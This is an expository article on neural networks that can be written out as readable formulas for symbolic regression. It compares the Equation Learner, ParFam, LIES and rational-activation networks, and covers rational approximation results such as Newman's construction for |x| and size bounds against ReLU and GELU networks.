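# Neural networks that can be written out as formulas: rational-function layers, base functions and what they offer over opaque networks

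## What it means for a network to be a formula

A symbolic network is a neural network that a person can write down after training as a formula short enough to read. Researchers build such networks mainly for the sciences, where they want both a good prediction and the law behind it, in a form they can check and reuse. The networks are used for symbolic regression, the task of finding a short formula that fits a set of data when neither its structure nor its constants are known in advance. Given measurements of a swinging pendulum, a researcher using ordinary regression would assume a shape, such as a straight line, and find the best slope. A researcher using symbolic regression would have to find out that the acceleration is proportional to the sine of the angle, and also find the constant that multiplies the sine.

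A neural network is a chain of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. Every unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and one more adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation. A common activation is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and takes thousands of small steps. In each step, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from the data, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

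### Exact is not enough

Anyone can write such a network out. With one input x and a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three units, a trained network might be

y = 0.8 tanh(1.3x − 0.2) − 1.1 tanh(0.4x + 0.9) + 0.5 tanh(2.1x − 0.7) + 0.3

This is a closed-form formula, meaning an expression made of finitely many variables, constants, arithmetic operations and named functions. It has ten constants, and a patient reader could sketch its graph. With a thousand units, it has 3,001 constants and fills seven or eight pages, even with every weight rounded to one decimal. A second hidden layer of a thousand units brings the number of inner tanh terms to a million when the expression is written in full, because each new unit contains a copy of the whole first layer. The expression is still exact and closed-form, but nobody will learn anything by reading it. People usually call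 a network a black box, or opaque, when they know its function only through a mass of weights that they cannot read as a rule.

Every neural network is literally a formula, so calling one a formula tells us little. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) acknowledge in *Interpretability and Explainability* that neural networks provide analytic expressions, but symbolic regression also requires the expressions to be parsimonious, such as x₁ + 2cos(x₂) + exp(x₃) + 0.1.

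There is no agreed cut-off for how parsimonious a formula must be, and researchers dispute what should count as interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives one well-known test, that a person should be able to take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, a linear model with enough variables can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) cites psychologists' estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two, which puts a formula with ten constants already at the limit.

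This is why sparsity matters so much in the field. A formula is sparse when most of the coefficients it could have had are exactly zero. The general polynomial of degree three in x and y has ten terms; 2xy − y³ uses two of them, so the other eight coefficients are zero. The zeros must be exact because a term with a coefficient of 0.0003 still has to be written out. To get them, designers commonly add an L1 penalty to the training error. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it pushes many of them to zero.

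But a short formula can still be hard to read. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, compare cos(x) with the first terms of its power series, 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. Both are short, and at x = 1 they differ by just over a thousandth, so data from a narrow range may not distinguish them. Most people would still choose the cosine because they know how it behaves outside that range. A more extreme case is the Meijer G-function, a complex integral with a handful of parameters that includes most familiar functions as special cases. A formula built from it can be very compact but mean nothing to most readers until someone translates it. A network that is interpretable by construction therefore needs few terms and familiar operations, as well as an exact expression.

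### Rational functions and base functions

The familiar operations come in two kinds. A rational function is one polynomial divided by another. Chemists have used a simple one for about a century, Langmuir's law for the amount of gas that sticks to a surface at pressure p:

q = c₁p / (c₂ + p)

Ratios like this add division to the addition, subtraction and multiplication already in polynomials, so they cover ordinary arithmetic. They can also have poles, which are inputs where the denominator is zero and the formula has no finite value. Langmuir's law has a pole at p = −c₂, which is harmless because c₂ is positive and a gas can't have negative pressure. But 1/(x − 2) has a pole at x = 2, which is a problem if the data run from 0 to 5.

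Some functions cannot be written as a ratio of polynomials. For example, no rational function equals the sine on the whole real line, because the sine crosses zero infinitely often and a polynomial does so only finitely often. To represent such functions, the designer gives the network base functions, which are non-rational functions such as the sine or the exponential. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) allows any continuous non-rational function as a base function.

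### Building a formula or imitating a network

To get a readable formula from a network, one can either train a network that is a formula from the start, or train an opaque network and then look for a formula that approximates it.

Martius and Lampert built the formula into their network from the start. Their Equation Learner (EQL) forms weighted sums like any other network, but its units then apply a sine, a cosine, a sigmoid (another S-shaped curve) or nothing at all, and some units multiply two of the sums together. An L1 penalty thins out the weights during training, and the connections that remain make up the formula. EQL found the correct expression for a pendulum from 1,000 noisy data points. The method has changed little in the ten years since. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, let the user choose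 the functions, then train a densely connected network, remove the connections that contribute least, retrain, and repeat. An algebra program then combines the remaining operations into a single expression, without approximation. Other designs change the components. In *ParFam*, for example, Scholl, Hauger and colleagues (2023) replace the weighted sums with rational functions.

Imitation works on a network that already exists. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer released the SymTorch software for this (*SymTorch*, 2026). A researcher picks a part of a trained network, records its inputs and outputs, and runs a formula search on those pairs. The search returns candidates ranging from short and rough to long and accurate, and the researcher chooses one.

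Rudin argues against relying on explanations that imitate an opaque model. Such an explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because then it would be the model and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Rudin was writing about decisions such as bail and parole, where the opaque model remains in use after it has been explained. The argument has less force in physics, where a scientist who likes the formula can discard the network and judge the formula by its own fit to the data. Tan and colleagues partly do this by replacing part of the network with the formula that imitates it and retraining the rest.

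When a network is built as a formula, the formula people read is also the function that makes the predictions, so there is initially no mismatch between them. If someone then shortens the formula by rounding the constants or dropping a few small terms, the result is a new function, and its distance from the trained one needs to be measured.

### What a person can do with a formula

Suppose training has produced Langmuir's law with its two constants, c₁ and c₂. As the pressure grows, the loading q approaches c₁, so c₁ is the most gas the surface can hold. Near zero pressure, the curve rises with slope c₁/c₂. The formula adds c₂ to a pressure, so c₂ must also be a pressure, and any other units would mean there is an error. An engineer who needs a given loading can solve the law for the pressure in one line, which gives c₂q/(c₁ − q). Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026), in *New Closed-Form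 Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*, want their approximations to be simple enough for people to integrate, differentiate and invert.

If a formula describes how a quantity changes, it can also be used to find the equilibria. If a population x grows at the rate rx(1 − x/K), setting the rate to zero gives two equilibria, 0 and K. For positive r and K, the rate is positive just below K and negative just above it, so the population returns to K after a small disturbance. With only a table of weights, one could find the equilibria for that one network numerically by trying many values of x, but this would not show that the upper one is always K, whatever the value of r.

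The most valuable use of a formula is probably to compare it with theory. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (Fox, Tran and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions that thermodynamics places on the adsorption of a single gas: the amount adsorbed must go to zero with the pressure, the slope at zero pressure must be finite, and the amount must never fall as the pressure rises. Langmuir's law meets all three. The Freundlich law, c₁p^(1/n), is an empirical curve that chemists designed to fit data, and it fails the second condition when n is greater than 1 because its slope at zero is infinite. Anyone who knows a little calculus can see this from the formula. Testing an opaque network at many pressures would suggest whether it meets the conditions but could not prove it, since the third condition applies to every positive value of p.

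Fox and colleagues also ran a formula search on Langmuir's own nitrogen measurements without enforcing the conditions. Only 2.2% of the expressions generated met the first condition, and 33% met the second. These figures are somewhat low because checks that ran out of time counted as failures. Some of the formulas that failed still fitted the data reasonably well, so a good fit was little evidence that a formula made physical sense. *AutoSR* (2026) makes the general point that neither a low error nor a short expression establishes that a formula has the intended scientific meaning. A readable formula can therefore be wrong, but researchers can examine it to find out.

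### The older way: genetic programming

Most programs for symbolic regression use genetic programming instead of training a network. John Koza popularised this method, which imitates natural selection, in 1992. The program stores each candidate formula as a tree, with operations at the forks and variables or constants at the tips, and starts from a population of random trees. It repeatedly draws a few trees and picks the one that fits the data best as a parent. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another, so that x·sin(y) and x + exp(y) can produce x·exp(y). Mutation changes an operation or a whole branch at random. The program scores the offspring and repeats the process for a fixed number of generations or until the fit is good enough. Modern versions also tune the constants of each candidate as they go. The resulting formulas use familiar operations because the population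 contains no others. However, Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) stress in *MorphingNet* that every new tree must be evaluated on all the data, which becomes slow when there are a million samples. Formulas also tend to accumulate parts that don't improve the fit. Aldeia (2025) notes in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a fast method that always finds the best formula. Even so, Aldeia judged that the best genetic systems still generally did better than neural models trained to write out expressions.

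### Three demands in conflict

A good method for finding formulas should cover a wide range of functions, be easy to train, and return something readable. Getting any two of these is fairly easy. An ordinary tanh network covers a wide range of functions and trains well, but no one can read it. A straight line is easy to fit and to read, but it fits very few functions. Genetic programming covers a wide range and returns readable results, but its search is slow and has no gradient to follow.

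Designers of symbolic networks try to achieve all three, but they keep having to give something up. Martius and Lampert left roots and logarithms out of EQL because these functions have restricted domains, and a weighted sum of inputs can easily fall outside them during training. ParFam has a single hidden layer, which makes it easier to train and read, but it cannot represent nested functions such as cos(√x). Some loss of accuracy may even be welcome. Tan and colleagues give the example of F = ma, which would be less useful as an explanation if it accounted for drag and relativity.

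The treatment of poles is one example of this conflict. Morina and colleagues allow only denominators that are positive for every real input, which keeps the network smooth and simplifies training. Applied strictly, this rule excludes Langmuir's law, because its denominator, c₂ + p, is zero at a negative pressure that no gas can have. A rational function that obeys the rule can approximate the law as closely as one likes over any range of pressures that a laboratory can reach. But a denominator that is positive everywhere must be constant or have degree at least two, so the substitute will be longer than the formula it replaces.

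## How rational layers and base functions are put together

### Weighted sums followed by special units

The Equation Learner (EQL) keeps the weighted sums of an ordinary network and changes only the units that receive them. Its sine, cosine, sigmoid and identity units each take one sum, which the identity units pass on unchanged, and its multiplication units each take two. After the last hidden layer, one more weighted sum gives the output.

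Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues (2024), in *SymbolNet*, adapted EQL to make fast, compact formulas for particle-physics experiments. They use this example of a formula that such a network can hold:

y = c₁ tanh(c₂x₂²) + c₃x₂x₄ sin(c₄x₃)

Two hidden layers are enough. The first squares x₂, multiplies x₂ by x₄ and takes the sine of c₄x₃. The second applies tanh to the scaled square and multiplies x₂x₄ by the sine. The output layer adds the two results, and all unused weights are zero. The several weights on the path to the second term multiply together into a single constant, c₃.

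Martius and Lampert limited each multiplication unit to two factors. One layer can then at most double the degree of a polynomial, so a network with two hidden layers can't go beyond degree four. An older kind of unit multiplies all its inputs at once, each raised to a trainable power. They avoided it because it tends to behave like a polynomial of high degree, which is rare in physics and risky outside the range of the data. With only two factors per unit, higher powers need more layers. To write x³, EQL needs one layer to form x² and a second to multiply it by x, with an identity unit carrying x through the first.

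EQL also has no way to divide, so it cannot write Langmuir's law.

### Division in the last layer

*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) replaced the final weighted sum with a division unit, which takes two weighted sums, a and b, and returns a/b. The unit works only for positive b, and during training it returns zero when b falls below a small threshold. Sahoo and colleagues argue that positive values are enough because quantities in nature do not diverge, so no measurement lies at a pole. If b is negative throughout the data, the network can flip the signs of both a and b, which leaves a/b unchanged.

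The first test function was sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1). A sine unit computes the numerator, and a multiplication unit with x₂ on both inputs computes x₂². The output layer then adds 1 to x₂² and divides the numerator by the result.

The network divides only in its output layer, a restriction meant to keep the design simple, but this limits the formulas more than it may seem to. The network cannot represent sin(x/y), because the division would have to come before the sine. It has one quotient for each output, so it can represent 1/x + 1/y only as (x + y)/(xy), which requires a multiplication unit for the denominator. Each further fraction in the sum makes the common denominator longer and requires more multiplications.

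### Rational functions in place of weighted sums

ParFam puts multiplication and division where EQL has its weighted sums. Scholl and colleagues write the whole network in one line:

f(x) = Qₖ₊₁(x, g₁(Q₁(x)), …, gₖ(Qₖ(x)))

Here x stands for all the input variables. Each Q is a rational function with trainable coefficients, and each g is a base function the user chooses. First, k rational functions turn the inputs into k numbers. Each number then goes through its own base function, and a final rational function combines the results with the original inputs.

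A single rational function can add, multiply and divide, so it can represent x³ with one coefficient in its numerator, where EQL needed two layers. The base functions cover what no ratio of polynomials can express, such as the exponential, which eventually outgrows every power of its input.

The bare x in the formula is a skip connection, which passes the inputs directly to the output layer. Without it, a variable could reach the output only through a base function. If the only base function were the sine, the output layer would receive only sines and could not represent even a straight line exactly. With the skip connection, ParFam can represent every rational function of the degrees the user allows without using the base functions.

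For their main benchmark, Scholl and colleagues chose the sine, the exponential and the square root as base functions. ParFam can handle the square root, which EQL left out, by computing √|Q|. To prevent overflow, it also makes the exponential grow linearly once its input passes about 10. A formula written with √Q or exp(Q) therefore matches the trained network only where these changes have no effect, which slightly weakens the claim that the network is its formula.

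### One formula, coefficient by coefficient

Take v/(1 + u). In a simple predator-prey model, this is the risk to each prey animal when there are u prey and v predators. More predators raise the risk, and more prey spread it out. A rational function of two variables with degree one above and below the line looks like this:

(a₀ + a₁u + a₂v) / (b₀ + b₁u + b₂v)

To get v/(1 + u), set a₂, b₀ and b₁ to 1 and the other three coefficients to zero.

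Other values of the six coefficients give the same function. Multiplying them all by 7, for example, gives 7v/(7 + 7u). Multiplying them by 0.001 also leaves the function unchanged, but it reduces the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, from 3 to 0.003. Training could therefore make the penalty tiny by shrinking every coefficient, without removing any terms. Scholl and colleagues prevent this by dividing the denominator's coefficients by their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example that length is √2, so the denominator becomes 0.707 + 0.707u and the numerator must be 0.707v. Anyone exporting the formula can cancel the common factor of 0.707.

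This still leaves two ambiguities. The first is the sign, since −v/(−1 − u) is the same function as v/(1 + u). Morina and colleagues remove it by requiring positive denominators. The second is a common factor. A network that allows degree two can also represent this function as v(1 + v)/((1 + u)(1 + v)), which has more terms but the same values wherever both are defined. Their definition of a rational function rules out common factors, but their set of allowed coefficients does not.

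Now add a base function and aim for v/(1 + u) + exp(−u). One exponential is enough, so k is 1 and the network has two rational functions. Q₁ has to produce −u. The exponential turns this into a new quantity, w = exp(−u), and the output function Q₂ receives u, v and w. Since Q₂ is a single fraction, the sum must go over a common denominator:

v/(1 + u) + w = (v + w + uw) / (1 + u)

The term uw has degree two, so the numerator of Q₂ needs degree two even though neither part of the original sum seems to call for it. The smallest network of this kind with equal degrees above and below the line in Q₁ has these coefficients:

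| Part of the network | Coefficients available | Non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Q₁, numerator, degree 1 in u and v | 3 | −1 for u |
| Q₁, denominator, degree 1 in u and v | 3 | 1 for the constant |
| Q₂, numerator, degree 2 in u, v and w | 10 | 1 each for v, w and uw |
| Q₂, denominator, degree 1 in u, v and w | 4 | 1 each for the constant and u |

Training has to find the right values for seven coefficients and set the other thirteen to zero. Again, this is not the only solution, even when the denominators are normalised. If Q₁ produces 3 − u, for example, the exponential is about twenty times too large, but smaller coefficients for w and uw in Q₂ compensate exactly.

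The common denominator matters when choosing degrees. One equation that Morina and colleagues tested, from a model of bacterial respiration, is

−xy/(0.5x² + 1) − x + 20

Written over one denominator, the equation has the numerator −0.5x³ + 10x² − xy − x + 20, which is cubic although nothing in the original form looks cubic. Morina and colleagues, who knew the equation in advance, gave the network a numerator of degree three. A researcher with only the data would have to guess the degrees or try several.

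### How the number of coefficients grows

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has

(n + d)! / (n! d!)

coefficients, which mathematicians write as the binomial coefficient "n + d choose d". It counts the ways of sharing out at most d factors among n variables. At degree four, two variables give 15 coefficients and ten variables give 1,001. A rational function has two polynomials, so with degree four above and below the line the totals are 30 and 2,002.

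In ParFam's output layer, each base function counts as an additional variable. Scholl and colleagues used numerators and denominators of degree two in the hidden layer, and a numerator of degree four and a denominator of degree three in the output layer. With two inputs and three base functions, the hidden layer has 36 coefficients and the output layer has 182, for a total of 218. With ten inputs, the total is 3,336. The user can reduce the number of coefficients by limiting the power of each base function in the output layer. Scholl and colleagues allowed only the first power, which loses little because exp(u)² is exp(2u) and the square of √u is u. With two inputs, this limit reduces the total from 218 to 140.

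EQL grows more slowly than ParFam as inputs are added, because a new input adds weights only to EQL's first layer. In a rational layer, every new variable can multiply all the others. Sahoo and colleagues used ten units of each type in every hidden layer of EQL. With two hidden layers, that makes 2,282 weights for two inputs and 2,682 for ten. ParFam is about ten times smaller than EQL for two variables but larger for ten.

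For this reason, Scholl and colleagues list problems with more than ten variables as one of ParFam's weaknesses. Even for smaller problems, they work through a series of networks with lower degrees or fewer base functions instead of training the full network at once. A faster version, DL-ParFam, uses a second, opaque network to suggest degrees and base functions from the data. Scholl and colleagues trained this second network on about four million artificial formulas and tested it on a benchmark of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Its first suggestion was the smallest sufficient network for 30.4% of the equations, and that network was among its first ten suggestions for 45.6%. Other suggestions can still succeed, because a larger network may also contain the formula. But these figures show that it is hard to tell from data alone which degrees and base functions a law needs.

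### More than one hidden layer

ParFam has a single hidden layer, so it cannot express nested functions such as cos(√x). To estimate how much it loses by this, Scholl and colleagues counted expression trees, the diagrams of formulas that genetic programming uses. With four variables and three base functions, about 90% of all trees with five operations have no such nesting, and about 82% of those with ten. The count favors ParFam because it assumes that the degrees are always high enough. It also gives every tree equal weight, so it is weak evidence of how often real laws contain nested functions. Scholl and colleagues argue from a handbook of physics formulas that compositions such as the sine of a cosine are uncommon.

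Morina and colleagues remove the limit by alternating rational layers and base functions as often as the user likes. With two hidden layers, their network is

f(x) = R(σ₂(r₂(σ₁(r₁(x)))), x)

where r₁, r₂ and R are rational and σ₁ and σ₂ are layers of base functions. For cos(√x), r₁ passes x on, σ₁ takes the root, r₂ passes the root on, σ₂ takes the cosine and R copies the result to the output.

As in ParFam, the skip connection goes only to the network's output, so the second rational layer receives only the values from σ₁. To represent exp(x sin x), that layer has to multiply x by sin x, but if σ₁ contains only sines, x itself doesn't reach it. A whole layer counts as one base function as long as some part of it isn't rational, so σ₁ can also include an identity unit that passes x forward.

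The same looseness makes EQL a special case. Its multiplication and identity units go into the σ layers beside the sines, and the r layers reduce to weighted sums. ParFam is the case with one hidden layer. The match is imperfect because the earlier designs do not require denominators to be positive everywhere. Langmuir's law breaks that rule, and so does v/(1 + u), although a term of exactly this form appears in the predator-prey model that Morina and colleagues used as a test.

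So far, the deeper networks have been studied mainly in theory. Morina and colleagues prove their theorems for any number of layers, but they ran all their experiments with ParFam's single hidden layer because they considered it expressive enough and easier to train.

### Products from sums of logarithms

A network can multiply by adding logarithms, as a slide rule does. The network in *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression* (Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues, 2025) uses no rational functions or multiplication units. Every hidden layer has exactly four units, whose initials spell LIES: a logarithm, an identity, an exponential and a sine. Only weighted sums connect the layers. Each layer also receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so variables remain available to later layers.

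Products and quotients take two steps:

ab = exp(ln a + ln b)

a/b = exp(ln a − ln b)

So v/(1 + u) becomes exp(ln v − ln(1 + u)). Multiplying and dividing differ only in the sign of a weight, and training can move smoothly from one to the other. A weight of 1/2 on a logarithm gives a square root, and a weight of 1/n on ln p gives p^(1/n), which is the Freundlich law without its constant. A LIES network can therefore learn the exponent. ParFam with the usual base functions cannot, because the coefficients in its rational functions are trainable but the exponents are fixed whole numbers, and writing a free exponent as exp(c ln p) would put one base function inside another.

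The drawback is that a real logarithm exists only for positive numbers. A weight of −1 can handle the sign of a factor that is always negative, but the method fails if a factor changes sign within the data, as sin θ can in the product x sin θ. Montazerin and colleagues replace the logarithm of anything below 0.005 with the logarithm of 0.005, which keeps training going but gives wrong products for negative factors. They also hold the exponential constant once its input reaches 4. They tested 61 of the 100 Feynman equations, leaving out trigonometric formulas with negative inputs and all formulas with more than four variables, because the deeper networks that the latter need are hard to thin out.

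Sums of products are also awkward. Montazerin and colleagues give √(x² + y² + z²), the distance of a point from the origin, as an example of a formula that needs a deep network. Each square needs its own exponential unit, and a layer has only one. In ParFam, the sum of squares is a polynomial with three non-zero coefficients, and taking its square root gives the distance.

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, took the same idea as far as it goes and reduced the building blocks to one operation:

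eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

Together with the constant 1, eml can produce every function on a scientific calculator. The exponential is eml(x, 1), because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The natural logarithm takes three nested operations, eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), and multiplication takes a tree eight levels deep. Odrzywołek uses complex numbers, where negative numbers have logarithms, so the factors in a product can be positive or negative. Montazerin and colleagues suggest using complex numbers in LIES for the same reason.

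Such a tree can be trained like a network, but only when it is shallow. With random starting weights, Odrzywołek recovered the correct formula in every run at depth two, in about a quarter of runs at depths three and four, and in fewer than 1% at depth five. All 448 attempts at depth six failed. Multiplication needs a tree of depth eight, well beyond the depths at which this training has worked. A small set of building blocks makes common operations long and therefore hard to learn, whereas a rational layer represents the product uv with one coefficient.

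### Two things called a rational network

The name "rational network" also refers to a different family of networks. *Padé Activation Units* (2019) and *Rational neural networks* (2020) describe ordinary networks that keep their weighted sums but replace the fixed activation function, such as tanh, with a trainable rational function of one variable. ParFam instead replaces the weighted sums with rational functions and applies familiar functions chosen by the user between them.

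Rational activations are meant to improve performance, and the networks that use them can be very large. In *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, Tang and Townsend (2026) put them into several image classifiers, including one with 28.3 million parameters. They also trained smaller networks to control simulated robots. In one of these, switching from a standard activation to rational ones added 80 parameters to the original 77,967, and the average score on a running task rose from 66 to 93. The network became no easier to interpret. Someone could plot the new activation curves to see the shapes they took in training, but the other parameters would be as hard to interpret as before.

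A network whose activations are all rational is itself a rational function of its inputs, because sums and compositions of rational functions are rational. In that sense it belongs to the same class as a ParFam network without base functions, but the two differ in degree. With the activations that *Rational neural networks* recommends, the degree of the whole function triples with each layer, while the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Ten layers give a degree of 59,049, so even with a single input, the function written as one fraction could have more than 100,000 coefficients. The high degree lets a small number of parameters describe sharp bends and sudden jumps, but it also makes the fraction impossible to read. The version that Tang and Townsend trained isn't a single fraction, because it has absolute values in the denominators to keep them away from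 zero. Gao and colleagues observe that the designers of rational activations never intended them to be exported as formulas.

Some designs fall in between. *Padé Neurons for Efficient Neural Models* (2026) describes neurons for image processing that each compute a ratio of two polynomials in several pixels. A layer of such neurons is a rational layer, since its trainable part consists of rational functions of many inputs, as in ParFam. But its inputs are pixels, and a single pixel has no meaning that would help a reader interpret a term. ParFam's formulas are readable because they have a few named variables, such as pressure or the number of prey, and most of their coefficients are zero.

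## What rational functions can represent, and with how many terms

A rational layer produces a readable formula only if a few of its coefficients are enough. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have mostly studied how closely rational functions of a given degree can approximate a target, whereas symbolic regression should recover the target itself. Rational functions approximate very well, but those results don't establish whether they can represent a target exactly with few coefficients.

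### Why division helps

The classic test is the function |x| between −1 and 1, which has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Richard Lipton (2009), in *the surprising power of rational functions*, gives this corner as the intuitive reason why low-degree polynomials fit |x| badly. Roughly, a polynomial of degree n needs a distance of about 1/n to make such a turn, so it rounds off the corner and misses the tip by a similar amount.

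A quotient can turn much faster, because dividing by a small number magnifies small changes. In 1964 Donald Newman used this to build a switch, a rational function that is close to 1 for positive x and close to −1 for negative x. Multiplying the switch by x gives approximately |x|. Newman started from a polynomial with n factors,

p(x) = (x + 1)(x + ξ)(x + ξ²) … (x + ξⁿ⁻¹), with ξ = e^(−1/√n)

and defined the switch as

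s(x) = (p(x) − p(−x)) / (p(x) + p(−x))

For positive x, the ratio p(−x)/p(x) is a product of n factors of the form (ξⁱ − x)/(ξⁱ + x). Each factor is smaller than 1 in size, and it is close to zero when x is close to ξⁱ. The numbers ξⁱ cluster towards zero, so almost every x has several of them nearby and the product is tiny. This makes p(−x) negligible compared with p(x), so s(x) is almost 1. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of s(x). The switch works poorly only when x is smaller than about e^(−√n), where |x| is itself so small that the error matters little.

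With n = 4, the recipe gives

|x| ≈ x²(2.20x² + 0.49) / (x⁴ + 1.64x² + 0.05)

At x = 0.5 this is 0.498. The largest error is about 0.03, close to the corner, compared with about 0.07 for the best polynomial of degree four.

Newman proved that the error is at most 3e^(−√n). For polynomials, work by Sergei Bernstein shows that the smallest possible error is about 0.28/n when n is large. At two particular degrees, the comparison looks like this:

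| Approximation of \|x\| | n = 25 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best polynomial, about 0.28/n | 0.011 | 0.0028 |
| Newman's guarantee, 3e^(−√n) | 0.020 | 0.00014 |
| Best rational function, about 8e^(−π√n) | 0.0000012 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

At degree 25, Newman's bound on the error is larger than the error a polynomial achieves. It becomes smaller at about degree 35, and at degree 100 it is about twenty times smaller. The bound is loose, though. For n = 4 it is 0.41, more than ten times the actual error of the formula above. Vyacheslavov (1974), in *Approximation of the function |x| by rational functions*, improved the exponent from √n to π√n, with an extra factor of n in front. The sharp rate in the last row, with its leading constant of 8, came later, and *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α* extends it to other powers of x. By that rate, the best rational function of degree 25 is about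 ten thousand times more accurate than the best polynomial of the same degree. A fraction of degree n has about twice as many coefficients as a polynomial of degree n, but doubling the polynomial's degree would only halve its error.

Newman's result was a surprise. Szüsz and Turán (1964) quote an earlier opinion that, for a broad class of functions, nonlinear methods could not improve on the order of accuracy of polynomials with the same number of parameters. This was nearly right for the class as a whole, because Newman also found functions in it, built from infinite series of faster and faster oscillations, for which rational functions do hardly better than polynomials. |x| is a favourable case because it is smooth except at one point. Many functions in science also have a sharp bend or a sudden jump in one place and are smooth elsewhere.

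### High degree from a few constants

A network can reach a high degree cheaply by feeding one simple rational function into another. An ancient method for finding square roots works this way. To find the root of x, start with t = 1 and repeatedly replace t with (t + x/t)/2. For x = 2, the first three steps give 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, with errors of about 0.09, 0.002 and 0.000002. The number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. As a single fraction, the result of the third step is

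(x⁴ + 28x³ + 70x² + 28x + 1) / (8x³ + 56x² + 56x + 8)

Every further step doubles the degree again, although the rule itself never changes.

*Rational neural networks*, by Boullé, Nakatsukasa and Townsend, applies this idea to the switch. The output of one switch passes through another, which pushes positive values closer to 1 and negative values closer to −1. Each switch is a cubic divided by a quadratic, with seven coefficients in total, and triples the degree. Four switches in a row reach degree 81 with 28 coefficients, while a general fraction of the same type has 163.

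ReLU, a very common activation in neural networks, returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. It equals (x + |x|)/2, so anything that approximates |x| also approximates ReLU. The error of a good rational approximation of degree n shrinks like e^(−c√n), where c is a constant, so doubling the number of correct digits takes about four times the degree. If every layer triples the degree, one or two more layers are enough. Boullé and colleagues prove that a rational network can approximate ReLU with error at most ε using a number of parameters that grows like log log(1/ε), and that no rational network can improve on this rate. In the other direction, a ReLU network needs on the order of log(1/ε) parameters even to approximate x². Doubling the digits therefore roughly doubles the size of the ReLU network, but adds only a fixed number of parameters to the rational one.

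Telgarsky had already shown in 2017 that ReLU networks and rational functions can approximate each other, but used fractions of high degree instead of compositions. For a ReLU network with M layers of k units, the number of parameters grows with kᴹ in Telgarsky's fraction and with kM in the composed version. For five layers of ten units, kᴹ is 100,000 and kM is 50, not counting the factors that depend on ε.

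The saving limits which fractions can be represented, because 28 adjustable numbers cannot produce every fraction that 163 can. Peiris, Díaz Millán and colleagues (2023) point out in *A comparison of rational and neural network based approximations* that searching all fractions of a given degree can in principle do at least as well as training a network with rational activations. They tested this on √|x − 0.25|, which has a sharper point than |x|. A network with ten hidden units, each a cubic over a quadratic, is a fraction with a numerator of degree 21 and a denominator of degree 20. The lowest maximum error it reached in 200 rounds of training, which took about nine minutes, was 0.056. Fitting a fraction of the same type directly took 11 seconds and gave a maximum error of 0.044. A ReLU network with ten hidden units got no lower than 0.088. Rational activations therefore did better than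 ReLU, but training did not find the best fraction of that type.

### Rational networks against smooth ones

Many large networks now use smooth activations such as GELU instead of ReLU. GELU looks like ReLU with a rounded corner and, in its usual approximate form, contains a tanh. Tang and Townsend prove that a rational network of size of order (log log(1/ε))³ can approximate GELU to within ε between −1 and 1. Their construction has three nested loops. The innermost computes square roots with steps much like those of the ancient method. The middle one uses these roots to compute logarithms, by repeatedly taking two kinds of average of a pair of numbers. The outermost uses the logarithms to solve for the tanh. Each loop needs about log log(1/ε) rounds, which gives the cube. They also prove that any rational network that approximates GELU this closely must have size at least of order log log(1/ε).

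For the converse, they prove that some rational functions require a GELU network with at least order log(1/ε) parameters, provided that its weights stay below a fixed limit. The proof uses a narrow spike,

η² / (x² + η²), with η = √ε

The spike has height 1 at x = 0 and falls to one half at x = ±η. Its second derivative at zero, which measures how sharply it curves, is −2/η², or −2/ε. For an allowed error of 0.0001, η is 0.01 and the curvature is −20,000.

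Any close approximation of the spike must also curve sharply. A function within 0.0001 of it is close to 1 at zero and close to one half at −0.01 and 0.01, so its curvature must reach nearly 10,000 somewhere between those points. In a GELU network with limited weights, each layer can multiply the slopes it receives by no more than a factor that depends on the weight limit and the layer's width. The network therefore needs a number of parameters of order log(1/ε) to reach a curvature of order 1/ε, while a rational function reaches it with one division by a small number.

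This argument depends on the limit on the weights. Without it, the first layer of a GELU network could multiply x by 100, stretching the spike to an ordinary width so that later layers would not need to produce a steep curve. This doesn't prove that a small network would succeed, because it would still have to reproduce the stretched curve accurately over a longer interval, but the lower bound would no longer follow. The theorem places no matching limit on the rational function, which may use a constant as small as η².

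The spike also becomes narrower as the required accuracy rises, so the lower bound does not apply to a fixed rational law, such as Langmuir's. For a fixed rational function with no poles on or near the interval, Tang and Townsend show that a GELU network of order (log(1/ε))² is enough. However, they do show a gap between the two kinds of network for one fixed function, |x|, whose corner forces any close smooth approximation to curve sharply.

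With natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1, (log log(1/ε))³ is about 18 for an error of one millionth, and log(1/ε) is about 14. The first expression becomes permanently smaller only when the error is below about 10⁻⁴⁰, far beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The real constants could make that threshold much higher or lower, but the theorems don't specify them. The theorems establish how the sizes grow, but are little help in determining which network is smaller at the accuracies people actually use.

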